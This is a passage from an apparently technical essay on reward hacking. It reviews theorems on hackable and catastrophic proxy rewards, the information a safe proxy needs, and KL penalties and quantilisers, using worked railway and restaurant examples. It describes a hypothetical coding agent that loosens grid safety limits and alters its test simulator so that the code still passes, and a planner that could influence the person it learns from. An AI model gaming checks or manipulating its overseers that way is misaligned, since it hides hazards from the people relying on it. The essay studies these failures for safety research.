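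Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the planner can choose any plan, including randomised ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all plans identically or one of them gives every plan the same score. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a post by a co-author of the paper, explains an easier version of the proof. If U and V are unhackable, they share a best plan and a worst plan. Rescale each measure so that the worst plan scores 0 and the best scores 1, and suppose a third plan scores 0.4 on U and 0.6 on V. Following the best plan with probability one half, and otherwise the worst, scores 0.5 on both. Switching from the third plan to this mixture raises U and lowers V, which contradicts the assumption that they are unhackable. The same argument works for any plan whose two scores differ, so each plan must score the same on U as on V.

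The theorem still holds if the planner considers only plans within any fixed margin of the proxy's maximum, only nearly deterministic plans or, according to the post, only plans close enough to a given starting plan. If the planner has only finitely many plans, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to V. But according to the post, one can get such a proxy by altering V very slightly, so this result is of little use to a designer who doesn't know V.

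The standard is too strict to decide whether anyone should use a proxy. A single pair of plans is enough to fail it, even if the planner would never consider either. It also treats both kinds of disagreement alike, although a plan with low U and high V is usually harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. They acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", but they also conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". Hackability doesn't imply that a reward is unsafe to optimise, only that nobody can prove it safe by showing that it is unhackable.

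Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan call this standard "clearly too restrictive" in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They count a reward function as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward. This excludes −V, since maximising −V lowers V but nobody would call it a failed proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the rest of their definition, which is that a correlated proxy is hackable if the plan that maximises it has a lower true reward than a reference plan. The threshold is the reference plan's true reward, so it depends on what the planner would otherwise have done. In Neth's example, maximising happiness falls below the threshold if the planner would otherwise have stayed at (3, 3), but not if it would have stayed at (2, 2).

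### How much a designer has to tell the planner

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study how much information about V a proxy needs to be safe. In their model, rewards depend only on outcomes and not on how the planner brings them about. They call such objectives consequentialist, in contrast to objectives that score actions directly, as when a program learns to imitate people. Rewarding outcomes is attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

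The designer sends the planner a message about V, and the planner constructs the proxy U from it. The planner learns exactly how its environment works only after constructing U, and then follows the plan with the highest expected U. The mutual information between V and U is the number of bits U contains about V, and it can't exceed the length of the message. If the message consists of choices between pairs of clips, and whoever selected the clips didn't know V, each choice adds at most one bit.

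Two baselines define what counts as a catastrophe:

- **Contemporary value** is the highest expected true utility of any plan chosen without information about V or the environment. A humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does no harm.
- **Primordial value** is the highest expected true utility from maximising a reward function that contains no information about V or the environment. The planner now knows its environment perfectly but has an arbitrary goal. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

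True utility lies between −1 and 1. Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings where the primordial value is close to 0 and the contemporary value is well above it. They pick a safety threshold between the two and call performance catastrophic if expected true utility is below it. Much worse results are possible, for example if the planner maximises −V. But the threshold may be as high as the contemporary value, in which case "catastrophic" means only worse than an uninformed plan.

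Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. The contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it today. Suppose the agent's reward depends on having few outages and on the code passing safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer who noticed this could correct the reward, but there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

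The last ingredient is attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which a planner that knows its environment can bring it about, averaged over the environments it might be in. Theorem 1 then gives a lower bound:

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × KL(T‖b)

Here T is the safety threshold and a is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The baseline b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true utility obtained in that case, which allows for outcomes with negative utility. KL(T‖b) is the divergence, in bits, between two coins that come up heads with probabilities T and b. The theorem assumes that the outcomes' true utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution and are independent of what is attainable.

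### A million menus

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a simplified case in which every outcome is either safe (V = 1) or unsafe (V = 0). The same steps apply to an example in which someone with severe allergies leaves written instructions for a friend who will order dinner. There are a million restaurants, each with its own menu, and only one will be open. On average, one dish in a thousand is safe, and knowing whether one dish is safe doesn't help predict whether another is.

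The friend follows the instructions to the letter, so the instructions in effect select one dish from each menu. If the writer knew nothing about the allergies, that dish would be safe 0.1% of the time. Raising the probability to 50% at a single restaurant requires at least KL(0.5‖0.001) = 3.98 bits of information about that menu, and these bits are useless at any other restaurant. Because the writer doesn't know which restaurant will be open, the instructions have to cover them all, which requires at least 3.98 million bits in total.

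Identifying a safe dish with certainty takes log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits. Doing this for half the restaurants and ignoring the rest takes an average of 4.98 bits per menu, which is more than the 3.98 bits needed when every menu is treated the same way.

In the mathematical version, the dishes are outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million. Marklund and colleagues sort the outcomes at random into a million groups and then draw the one group that is attainable. Each outcome keeps the same chance of being attainable, and the proof splits into a million separate problems whose costs are summed. In their simplified case, ordinary plans lead to safe outcomes more often than an arbitrary goal does, so a planner with no information can be fairly safe while a capable one with a poor proxy is not.

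A threshold of 0.5, a baseline term of 0.001 and an attainability of one in a million therefore give a bound of about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. This is a manageable amount, roughly the size of a novel in plain text. Collecting it from pairwise choices would take at least 4 million of them, which is a lot but not impossible. A smaller message can still be useful, since with 1 million bits the bound allows an expected true utility of about 0.165, compared with 0.001 with no information.

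The table shows how the bound changes with the two inputs.

| Attainability | Baseline term 0.001 | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.50 MB | 1.12 MB | 1.74 MB |
| One in a billion | 0.50 GB | 1.12 GB | 1.74 GB |
| One in a trillion | 0.50 TB | 1.12 TB | 1.74 TB |

The message becomes a thousand times longer when outcomes are a thousand times harder to attain, whereas shrinking the baseline term by the same factor adds only about 5 bits per group of outcomes.

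### Which assumptions make the bound astronomical

Marklund and colleagues think the real figure is far more than a designer could supply. For the coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, and specifying one might take terabytes. The planner may be unable to attain that outcome, so the designer also needs to specify alternatives, perhaps millions or billions of them.

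The bound, however, counts the bits needed to identify *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to write one out. For the divergence to reach a terabyte at a threshold of 0.5, the baseline term would have to be about 2 to the power of −16 trillion. That isn't absurd if a random outcome is a random terabyte of data, since nearly all such files are gibberish. But a designer could rule out gibberish with one short rule, just as "nothing with nuts" might cover most of a million menus in the restaurant story. The model doesn't allow such rules, because it assumes that the true utility of one outcome gives no information about any other.

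Theorem 2 relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true utility, while different cells remain independent. The bound keeps its form, but a is now the probability that the planner can reach at least one outcome in the most attainable cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much. In a deterministic environment, if the outcomes in a cell are always attainable or unattainable together, the cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome.

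The bound then depends on how closely attainability is linked within a cell. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million. If they are all attainable together or not at all, the bound stays at 4 million bits. If each is attainable independently, the planner can reach at least one of them with probability 0.63, and the bound falls to 6.3 bits. Assuming that outcomes are attainable together is reasonable when they differ by one character in a log file, but much less reasonable for a cell like "the grid ran all year without a blackout", which can be achieved in many unrelated ways.

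A single reliable option has the same effect. If the planner can always stay switched off, and the designer values all the outcomes in which it does so equally, these outcomes form a cell with an attainability of 1, and the bound is only 4 bits. The theorem therefore can't rule out a short message, but because it gives only a minimum, it doesn't show that a 4-bit message would be safe.

The remaining assumption is that the designer fixes the proxy before the planner learns about its environment. In the restaurant story, this assumption multiplies the number of bits needed by a million. If the friend could phone from the restaurant that turned out to be open, they would need to discuss only one menu, and 3.98 bits could be enough for a 50% chance of a safe dish. Marklund and colleagues propose learning preferences online, while the planner is at work. The designer can comment on what the planner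 does, and the planner can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and infer the designer's wishes from clues in its surroundings.

They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe. A phone call helps only if the friend makes it before ordering, and a planner that maximises a fixed U has no reason to ask. The designer must also be able to judge the proposed plan, which is difficult if its consequences would fill terabytes. And a planner that learns from a person's answers may be able to influence them, as with the reward sensors in Everitt and Hutter's work. Still, online learning removes the assumption that contributes most to the bound, so it deserves at least as much attention as sending a longer message. (The other remedy they discuss is to limit how hard the planner maximises, which can make even a proxy with very little information useful.)

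### Proxies that pass a test

Designers usually check a proxy before they rely on it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a harmful proxy could pass such a check. In the paper's model, researchers train a planner until its value function satisfies some test of similarity to V, then deploy it. The planner's power to shape the world then grows without limit.

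The results hold for any method of optimising that meets their definition of an optimiser. This is a rule that takes a starting distribution over outcomes, a target function and an amount of power k, and returns a new distribution. The conditions are:

1. With k = 0, the distribution stays the same.
2. The expected value of the target never falls as k rises.
3. As k grows without limit, the probability that the target exceeds any level below its highest possible value approaches 1.
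4. The expected value of the target approaches its highest possible value.

For bounded targets, the last two conditions are equivalent. One optimiser is the exponential tilt, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(k × target) and rescales. Another picks an outcome with the maximum score.

A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution, expected true utility ends up at or below η as k grows. If η is the lowest possible true utility, the proxy is called *catastrophic*. This definition is demanding enough to exclude a proxy that gives its top score to two outcomes, one wonderful and one terrible, because some optimisers would settle on the wonderful one.

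The first result concerns a world with N outcomes, each with a value V between 0 and 1. The test allows the proxy to disagree with V on a share β of the outcomes, by any amount. If V varies and no outcome has V = 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass if and only if β is at least 1/N, so one wrong value is enough. The proof uses a proxy that matches V except on the worst outcome, which it scores as 1. The planner in the small railway junction example goes wrong in the same way.

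If m outcomes are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must also undervalue all of them, since otherwise an optimiser could choose one. If V takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy can pass if and only if β is at least (m + 1)/N. With a million outcomes, 1,000 of them perfect, a test that allows 1,000 disagreements excludes every catastrophic proxy, but one that allows 1,001 does not.

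In the second result, a state of the world is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. V and U are continuous, and each reaches both 0 and 1. The test draws states at random from a probability density, and U passes if the chance that it differs from V by more than α is less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that for every such V and all positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes.

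To construct such a proxy, they first trim V by at most α, so that its highest values are a little below 1 and its lowest a little above 0. They then add a spike that rises to 1 at the worst state, and another that falls to 0 somewhere else. The spikes can be as thin as the test requires. If they take up a millionth of the space and the researchers check 10,000 states drawn uniformly at random, there is a 99% chance that no check lands on a spike. But the worst state is now the only one with a score of 1, and every optimiser eventually ends up there.

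The example shows why the kind of accuracy matters more than the amount. If the test limited the error to α *everywhere*, the loss could not exceed 2α. Allowing exceptions in a tiny share of the states removes this guarantee, because the error in those states can be any size. Designers can seldom avoid such exceptions. *Correlated Proxies* reports that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

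### Counting everything but weighting it wrongly

Cross and colleagues' third result concerns a kind of proxy that Neth mentions, which includes every feature that matters but trades them off at the wrong rates. The result assumes that V and U both increase with every feature and that the set of feasible states is bounded. The planner then ends up on the Pareto frontier, where no feature can increase unless another decreases. They prove that an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists if and only if some point on the frontier has a true utility of η or less. Every point on the frontier, however lopsided, maximises some proxy that values all the right features.

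We can apply this to Neth's example of happiness and beauty, with the same resource limit as before. Suppose the proxy counts both features but gives happiness too much weight.

| Weight on happiness (beauty = 1) | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

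The lowest true utility on the frontier is 4.25, so no proxy that increases with both features can be η-catastrophic for any η below that. Leaving beauty out of the proxy gives the same worst case, so including every feature doesn't improve it here. Including every feature does help when the error in the weights is smaller. Doubling the weight on happiness lowers true utility by only 0.17, and a planner that starts from (3, 3), with a true utility of 6, still benefits if the weight is wrong by less than a factor of four.

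The worst feasible state, with no happiness and no beauty, is not on the frontier, so maximising a proxy of this kind will never lead there. A completely catastrophic proxy requires an unusually shaped feasible region, with a point from which every other feasible point has more of one feature and less of another, like the tip of a diamond that slopes downwards. Cross and colleagues describe such regions as possible but "not terribly natural".

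### From existence to likelihood

Cross and colleagues prove that some proxy would pass a test and cause a catastrophe, but not that most would. They admit that the proxy with the spikes is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be well aligned.

The informal argument that inspired this work goes further. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* summarises it as the claim that if we modify our values and heavily optimise the world for the result, "we are likely to end up in a valueless world". The paper traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, which gives the example of an AI whose makers forget to specify boredom and get an endlessly repetitive future. Proving that such an outcome is likely would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce.

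Cross and colleagues suggest a distribution that favours simple functions, since there is some evidence that machine learning does too. Adding a spike to V at its worst state seems to make it more complicated, which suggests that such proxies are rare. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function, and one can choose a language that makes any particular proxy as probable or improbable as one likes. To settle the matter, we would need to know which functions are simple for a real training process.

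Theorem 1 of Marklund and colleagues concerns typical proxies, because it averages over the designer's possible preferences, the possible environments and the resulting proxies. If U contains too few bits, expected true utility falls below the threshold however the designer constructed U, so the harm doesn't depend on an unlucky spike. This is a much stronger claim than that a harmful proxy exists, but it assumes that outcomes, or cells of outcomes, have independent utilities. People's preferences are highly structured, and nobody has shown how much of the bound would remain if the model included that structure.

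Neither paper shows that training would produce a planner that finds the harmful outcome. Marklund and colleagues assume a planner that knows its environment and maximises U perfectly. They note that developers often stop training early and deploy systems with fixed parameters. Such systems don't explicitly maximise anything, though they might behave as if they did. In Cross and colleagues' model, training produces some value function that passes the test, and unlimited optimisation follows.

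Experiments have to fill this gap, and the results so far are mixed. Pan and colleagues (2022), cited by Skalse and colleagues, built proxies by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. They built these proxies to study failure, so their figure, like Karwowski and colleagues' figure for random rewards, is a poor guide to how often carefully designed proxies fail.

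How far the planner moves from its starting distribution also matters. Suppose the spike covers a region with probability one in a million under that distribution. A planner that always ends up in the region must have a KL divergence of at least ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, from the starting distribution. A planner limited to a smaller divergence can't put all its probability there, however high the spike is.

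## KL control: seeking utility while staying near a reference

A planner penalised for departing from familiar behaviour can gain much of the benefit of a flawed proxy and still mostly avoid a disaster that the proxy rewards. This works if the disaster is rare under the reference distribution and the penalty is strong enough, but the proxy's score doesn't show how strong the penalty must be. A quantiliser, which limits how much more likely any action can become than it is under the reference, needs less information to guarantee a result. Both methods make it hard to use good ideas that the reference rarely produces.

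### Two problems with one name

Researchers use the name "KL control" for two different problems. One is matching, in which the planner minimises KL(q‖P̃), the divergence of its outcomes from a desired distribution. Champion, Grześ and Bowman (2021), in *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing*, describe active inference as a generalisation of KL control. In the other, the planner has a utility U and a reference p, and it maximises

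J(q) = Σ q(o) U(o) − (1/λ) KL(q‖p)

Each nat of divergence costs 1/λ units of utility, so a larger λ means more optimisation pressure. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the solution, which is the exponential tilt of the reference:

q*(o) = p(o) exp(λU(o)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(o) exp(λU(o))

The proof takes two lines. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives U(o) = (1/λ)[ln(q*(o)/p(o)) + ln Z]. Substituting this for U in J makes the terms in p cancel, which leaves

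J(q) = (1/λ)[ln Z − KL(q‖q*)]

The divergence is smallest, at zero, when q = q*, so J is highest there. (The highest value of J, ln Z divided by λ, is also important in risk-sensitive planning.)

By the last formula, maximising J is the same as minimising the divergence from q*, so a planner that matches P̃ = q* makes the same choices as one that maximises utility minus the penalty. The formula is true for every q, so this holds even if no available plan produces q* exactly. Both planners then choose the available distribution that diverges least from q*.

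One can also start from a desired distribution P̃ and derive the utility it implies, using λU = ln(P̃/p). The result depends on the reference p, which describes what would have happened anyway. Suppose P̃ gives 0.9 to one outcome and 0.1 to another. If p is uniform, utility is higher for the first outcome. If p is 0.99 and 0.01, matching P̃ means making the second outcome ten times as common, and λU is −0.10 for the first outcome and 2.30 for the second, so the preference is reversed.

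### The penalty as the price of thinking

Ortega and Braun wanted to describe decision-makers that lack the resources to find the best option, such as an antelope that would be eaten if it considered every escape route. They were not concerned with faulty proxies. They start with a gas molecule in a box. Pushing the molecule into a fraction p of the box takes work proportional to −ln p, and they treat a decision the same way, as work that turns an uncertain state into a more certain one.

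The derivation assumes that the penalty for a change depends only on probabilities, that the penalties for successive steps add up, and that less probable results have larger penalties. Since the probabilities of successive steps multiply, the penalty must be a logarithm, −(1/λ) ln(probability). The KL penalty is how much larger this penalty is, on average over results drawn from the planner's distribution q, when it is computed with the reference probabilities instead of q's.

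At λ = 0 the decision-maker follows the reference, and as λ grows it approaches the perfect maximiser. On this interpretation, λ depends on how much computation the decision-maker has available. More computation raises λ whether or not the utility function deserves more trust, so anyone who uses the penalty for safety has to set λ on other grounds.

### What a preference built from utility alone assumes

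A prior preference built from utility alone, P̃(o) = exp(U(o))/Z, is an exponential tilt with λ = 1 and a uniform reference. A planner that matches it therefore weights all outcomes equally before accounting for utility, so an outcome that occurs once in a million years gets the same starting weight as one that occurs every day.

The uniform reference isn't neutral either, because it depends on how one lists the outcomes. If a railway's outcomes are listed as three safe routes and a crash, a uniform reference gives the crash a probability of 25%. Listing ten kinds of crash separately raises the total probability of a crash to 10/13, or about 77%.

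A designer who wants rare and untested outcomes to count for less has to build that into the preference by using P̃(o) ∝ p(o) exp(λU(o)) with a realistic p. Some active inference planners have a related term. For example, the habits in de Vries and colleagues' scheme make familiar plans more probable, but they affect outcomes only indirectly.

### A railway junction

Cross and colleagues illustrate their theorems with a program that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. If both trains go straight, neither loses time. If only one turns, it is delayed, and if both turn, they crash. The program's values match people's for every outcome except the crash, which people value at 0 and the program values at 1.

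| Setting | Human value V | Program's value U | Reference p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Both turn (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |

The last column is an assumption, because Cross and colleagues do not specify a reference. It describes operators who choose at random among the safe settings and cause a crash 1% of the time. A plain maximiser of U would crash the trains every time. The next table shows what the exponential tilt does instead.

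| λ | Chance of a crash | Average U | Average V | Average V with a uniform reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 62% | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

With the realistic reference, the human value rises from 0.66 to a peak of about 0.82 near λ = 9, then falls below its starting point at about λ = 25. The proxy rises throughout. With a uniform reference, the human value falls from the start.

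Differentiating the tilt explains both columns. Each probability q(o) changes with λ at the rate q(o) × (U(o) − average U), so the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with U under q. For U itself, this is the variance, which cannot be negative. Average U therefore never falls as λ increases, and it cannot be used to detect that λ is too high. For V, the rate at λ = 0 is +0.040 with the realistic reference and −0.010 with the uniform one. The rate is negative in the second case because the uniform reference gives the crash a probability of 25%, which is enough for the program's one mistake to outweigh what it gets right about the safe settings.

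The reference protects the trains by giving the crash a handicap. The logarithm of the odds of a crash against both trains going straight is

ln(0.01/0.33) + λ(1.0 − 0.9) = −3.50 + 0.1λ

The crash's log-probability starts 3.50 nats lower and gains 0.1 nats for each unit of λ, so the two outcomes are equally likely at λ = 35. If the crash had a reference probability of one in a million, it would start 12.7 nats lower, and the two would be equally likely at λ = 127. Making the crash 10,000 times rarer therefore multiplies the λ needed by less than four. Unless the reference rules out crashes completely, a large enough λ always leads to one.

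### Goldilocks' law

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues prove that some benefit of this kind is available even when the proxy contains very little information. Their reference distribution gives the same probability to every plan that is best for a planner without information, so its average true utility is the contemporary value. The planner then learns its environment and maximises expected U minus a KL penalty.

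Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' law) requires only that there be some chance that these plans will differ in true utility once the environment and V are known. Then, for any K > 0, there is a proxy with at most K bits of information about V, and a pressure λ > 0, for which the planner's expected true utility is higher than the contemporary value.

A simple example shows why K can be so small. Suppose the designer sends a finely rounded copy of V with probability one in a thousand, and otherwise sends a constant proxy. On average, this scheme conveys at most a thousandth of the information in the rounded copy, and the designer can lower that bound by sending the copy less often. When the proxy is constant, leaving the reference would only incur the penalty, so the planner stays there and gets the contemporary value. When the planner receives the copy, U and V have positive covariance whenever the plans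 differ, and a little pressure raises V.

This result is weaker than its name suggests. It holds for *some* proxy, which may not be one the designer has. For the railway program with a uniform reference, every positive λ lowers true utility. The theorem doesn't establish how large the gain is, and in the rare-copy example it would be tiny. It also doesn't show that true utility must fall again as λ grows. With that proxy, increasing λ never lowers true utility, because a constant proxy leaves the planner at the reference at every λ. The evidence for a fall comes from Marklund and colleagues' other theorems, which apply to planners without a penalty.

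The theorem also doesn't give the right λ, which depends on what the proxy gets wrong. If people valued a crash at −10 instead of 0, the best λ for the railway would drop from about 9 to about 0.7, and the expected human value would rise only from 0.560 to 0.562. The program's values and the reference are the same in both cases, so people couldn't use them to choose between these λs. They could sample the planner's choices and check whether V is still rising with U, but at a real junction this would probably require causing some crashes.

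Marklund and colleagues mention two common ways to limit optimization pressure in AI training, which are keeping a system close to the one it started from and stopping its training early. They interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. For the KL penalty, this limit can be stated exactly. The average divergence from a fixed reference is at least as large as the mutual information between the environment and the chosen plan, so a planner with a small divergence cannot tailor its plan closely to its environment.

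### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor proposed a different limit in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI summarised. Her quantiliser ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction f of the reference distribution. If the reference describes what a person might do, a quantiliser with f = 0.1 acts as that person would in the best 10% of cases, as judged by the proxy.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a full definition. Every action above the cut-off gets its reference probability divided by f, the action at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, and the others get none. So no action has a probability above p(a)/f. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including a cost that nobody has thought of. Then

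Σ q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [p(a)/f] c(a) = (1/f) × expected cost under the reference

With f = 0.1, the expected cost is at most 10 times the reference's, and with f = 0.01 it is at most 100 times.

MIRI gives the example of a system that has to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness. If the reference is a person who would do this with probability one in a billion, a quantiliser with f = 0.01 does it with probability at most one in ten million, whatever its proxy score. One objection to agents that settle for a good enough result is that they might build a maximiser to do the work. The same limit answers this objection for a quantiliser, which would build one at most 1/f times as often as the reference would.

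Taylor also proved that quantilisers are the best strategies with this kind of guarantee. If one knows only that the reference has an expected cost of k, the worst possibility is that all the cost falls on the action whose probability has increased by the largest factor. The expected cost is then k times that factor. To guarantee an expected cost of at most k/f, one must therefore keep every factor to at most 1/f. Under that restriction, a strategy gets the highest expected U by raising the probability of the top-ranked action to the limit and continuing down the ranking until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantiliser does.

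At the railway junction, the crash has the highest proxy score, so it is always in the selected group.

| f | Chance of a crash | Average U | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.34 | 3% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The best result, 0.87, is higher than the tilt achieves at any λ. We can also find the best f without measuring V for the quantiliser's own choices. If the proxy is never below an action's true utility and exceeds it by k on average under the reference, expected true utility is at least the expected proxy minus k/f. Here k is 0.01, because the proxy is too high by 1 in crashes, which make up 1% of cases. This lower bound peaks at 0.87, when f = 0.34.

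Overestimating k does limited damage. A designer who thought k was 0.1 would choose f = 0.67 and get a true utility of 0.79. Underestimating k is more dangerous, because someone who had seen no crashes in the records might set it to zero and then see no reason not to maximise.

### When the proxy underrates some actions

Carey shows how much the guarantee depends on the direction of the proxy's errors. He writes true performance as the proxy plus an unknown implicit reward, and assumes only that the implicit reward averages at least −k over human demonstrations. If the implicit reward has a fixed upper bound, so the proxy can underrate an action only by a limited amount, quantilising gives the best guarantee.

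Without that limit, large errors can cancel out in the average. Suppose one of the slow settings at the junction had a huge hidden benefit and the crash a huge hidden cost, sized so that the errors averaged zero under the reference. A quantiliser that discarded the slow setting and kept the crash could do arbitrarily badly. Carey proves that if errors can be unlimited in both directions, only imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee. If the proxy can underrate utility by any amount but overrate it by at most c, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full maximisation, whose true utility is at most c below its proxy score.

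Carey also built quantilisers for three simulated tasks by training programs to copy only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finishing line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy measured how far it leaned. In the third, a pinball game, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the true reward penalised this.

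The programs that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three tasks and achieved lower true rewards than the quantilisers. Compared with plain imitation, a quantiliser with f = 0.01 did much better at hopping, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. Carey's abstract therefore overstates the results when it reports that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks". The theoretical guarantee applied only in pinball. One likely difficulty is that a small f leaves few examples to copy, since 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four.

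### Limiting every ratio or the average logarithm

Quantilisers and KL penalties both restrict the ratio q/p, which is how many times more likely an outcome has become. A quantiliser limits the largest ratio, while a KL penalty increases with the average logarithm of the ratio. *Renyi divergence* is a family of measures that includes both KL divergence and the logarithm of the largest ratio. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* notes that penalising the logarithm of the largest ratio gives an approximate quantiliser.

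We can compare the two methods at the railway junction by matching their KL divergence from the reference. A quantiliser with f = 0.34 has a divergence of ln(1/0.34) = 1.08 nats, as does a tilt with λ of about 17.

| | Quantiliser | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Average U | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Chance of a crash | 2.9% | 14.2% |
| Average V | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The tilt has the higher proxy score because no other distribution gets a higher average U for the same divergence. This would be an advantage if the proxy were right, but here the tilt gets the extra 0.006 by crashing nearly five times as often as the quantiliser. At 2.30 nats, the divergence of a quantiliser with f = 0.1, the tilt crashes 54% of the time and the quantiliser 10%.

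The difference is much larger for rarer outcomes. Suppose an outcome has a reference probability of one in a million. A quantiliser with f = 0.34 can raise this to about three in a million. A planner whose only constraint is a divergence limit of 1.08 nats can raise it to about 10%, because divergence depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio, so each unit of probability moved there adds only about 13.8 nats.

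A KL penalty does come with a guarantee, but it requires different information about the errors. Putting the error X in place of U in the formula for the maximum of J gives, for every q,

average X under q ≤ (1/λ) KL(q‖p) + (1/λ) ln[average of exp(λX) under p]

True utility is the proxy minus the error, so it is at least the penalised objective J minus the last term. That term contains the average of exp(λX), which a few extreme errors can make very large, whereas the quantiliser's guarantee needs only the average of X. At the junction with λ = 5, the inequality guarantees a human value of at least 0.58, and the actual value is 0.79. With heavy-tailed errors, the average of exp(λX) can be infinite, in which case the inequality gives no lower bound.

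### Poor references, repeated choices and lost performance

Both methods assume that the reference is reasonably safe, and MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers depend strongly on it. A tenfold increase in expected harm may still be negligible if the reference does negligible harm, but not if the reference carries an appreciable risk of disaster. MIRI also reports that quantilisers do badly if ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. With a uniform reference at the junction, the best quantiliser has f = 0.75 and gets a human value of 0.53, slightly better than the reference's 0.50, but it crashes the trains a third of the time.

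A reference can also be safe but useless. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a program that can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do. If it learns its reference by imitating people, the reference may almost never fill in a puzzle correctly. If the reference solves one puzzle in a billion, a quantiliser with f = 0.01 solves at most one in ten million, even though the program can work out the answer. Setting f low enough to let it solve the puzzle would remove nearly all the protection.

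Repeated choices weaken the quantiliser's bound. Suppose a harmful plan takes ten unusual steps, each with a probability of 1% under the reference, so the whole sequence has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰. A planner that quantilises each step separately with f = 0.1 can raise the probability of each step to 10%, which makes the sequence ten billion times more likely. Harms that arise separately at each step and add up are less of a problem, since their expected total grows by at most a factor of ten if the reference would face the same situations.

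Quantilising the whole sequence at once restores the tenfold limit, but makes the planner much less useful. At ten independent junctions, the reference sends both trains straight every time with probability 0.33¹⁰, or about 1 in 65,000. A quantiliser that chooses the full sequence with f = 0.1 does this with probability at most 1 in 6,500. One that chooses separately at each junction with f = 0.34 does it 74% of the time. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to repeated decisions by assuming that costs are independent, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the best plan. The assumption excludes the most worrying case, in which each step is harmless but the combination does damage.

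KL penalties add up over time instead of multiplying, which makes them easier to apply to long plans. But the total can still become large. At λ = 5, the railway planner diverges from the reference by 0.34 nats per junction, or 34 nats over a hundred junctions. If a planner could concentrate all 34 nats on one event, it could make that event certain even if the reference probability was about two in a million billion. So a limit that seems strict at each step may allow almost anything over a long enough plan.

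The loss in performance is hardest to avoid when the aim is to do something new. A cure nobody has thought of is as improbable under a human reference as a catastrophe nobody has thought of, and both methods can tell them apart only by the proxy. Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting a planner's capabilities also limits its value. Taylor suggests a compromise, *targeted-impact* quantilisation, which restricts the planner's effects only in a chosen domain and lets it have a large impact elsewhere, but this requires the designer to know which domains are dangerous.

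LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. Carey's experiments show that simple versions can be built, at least where human demonstrations already include good performances. The quantiliser's guarantee requires less knowledge of extreme errors, but KL penalties are much easier to add to existing training methods, and AI developers use them widely.

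## When a KL penalty fails to protect the goal

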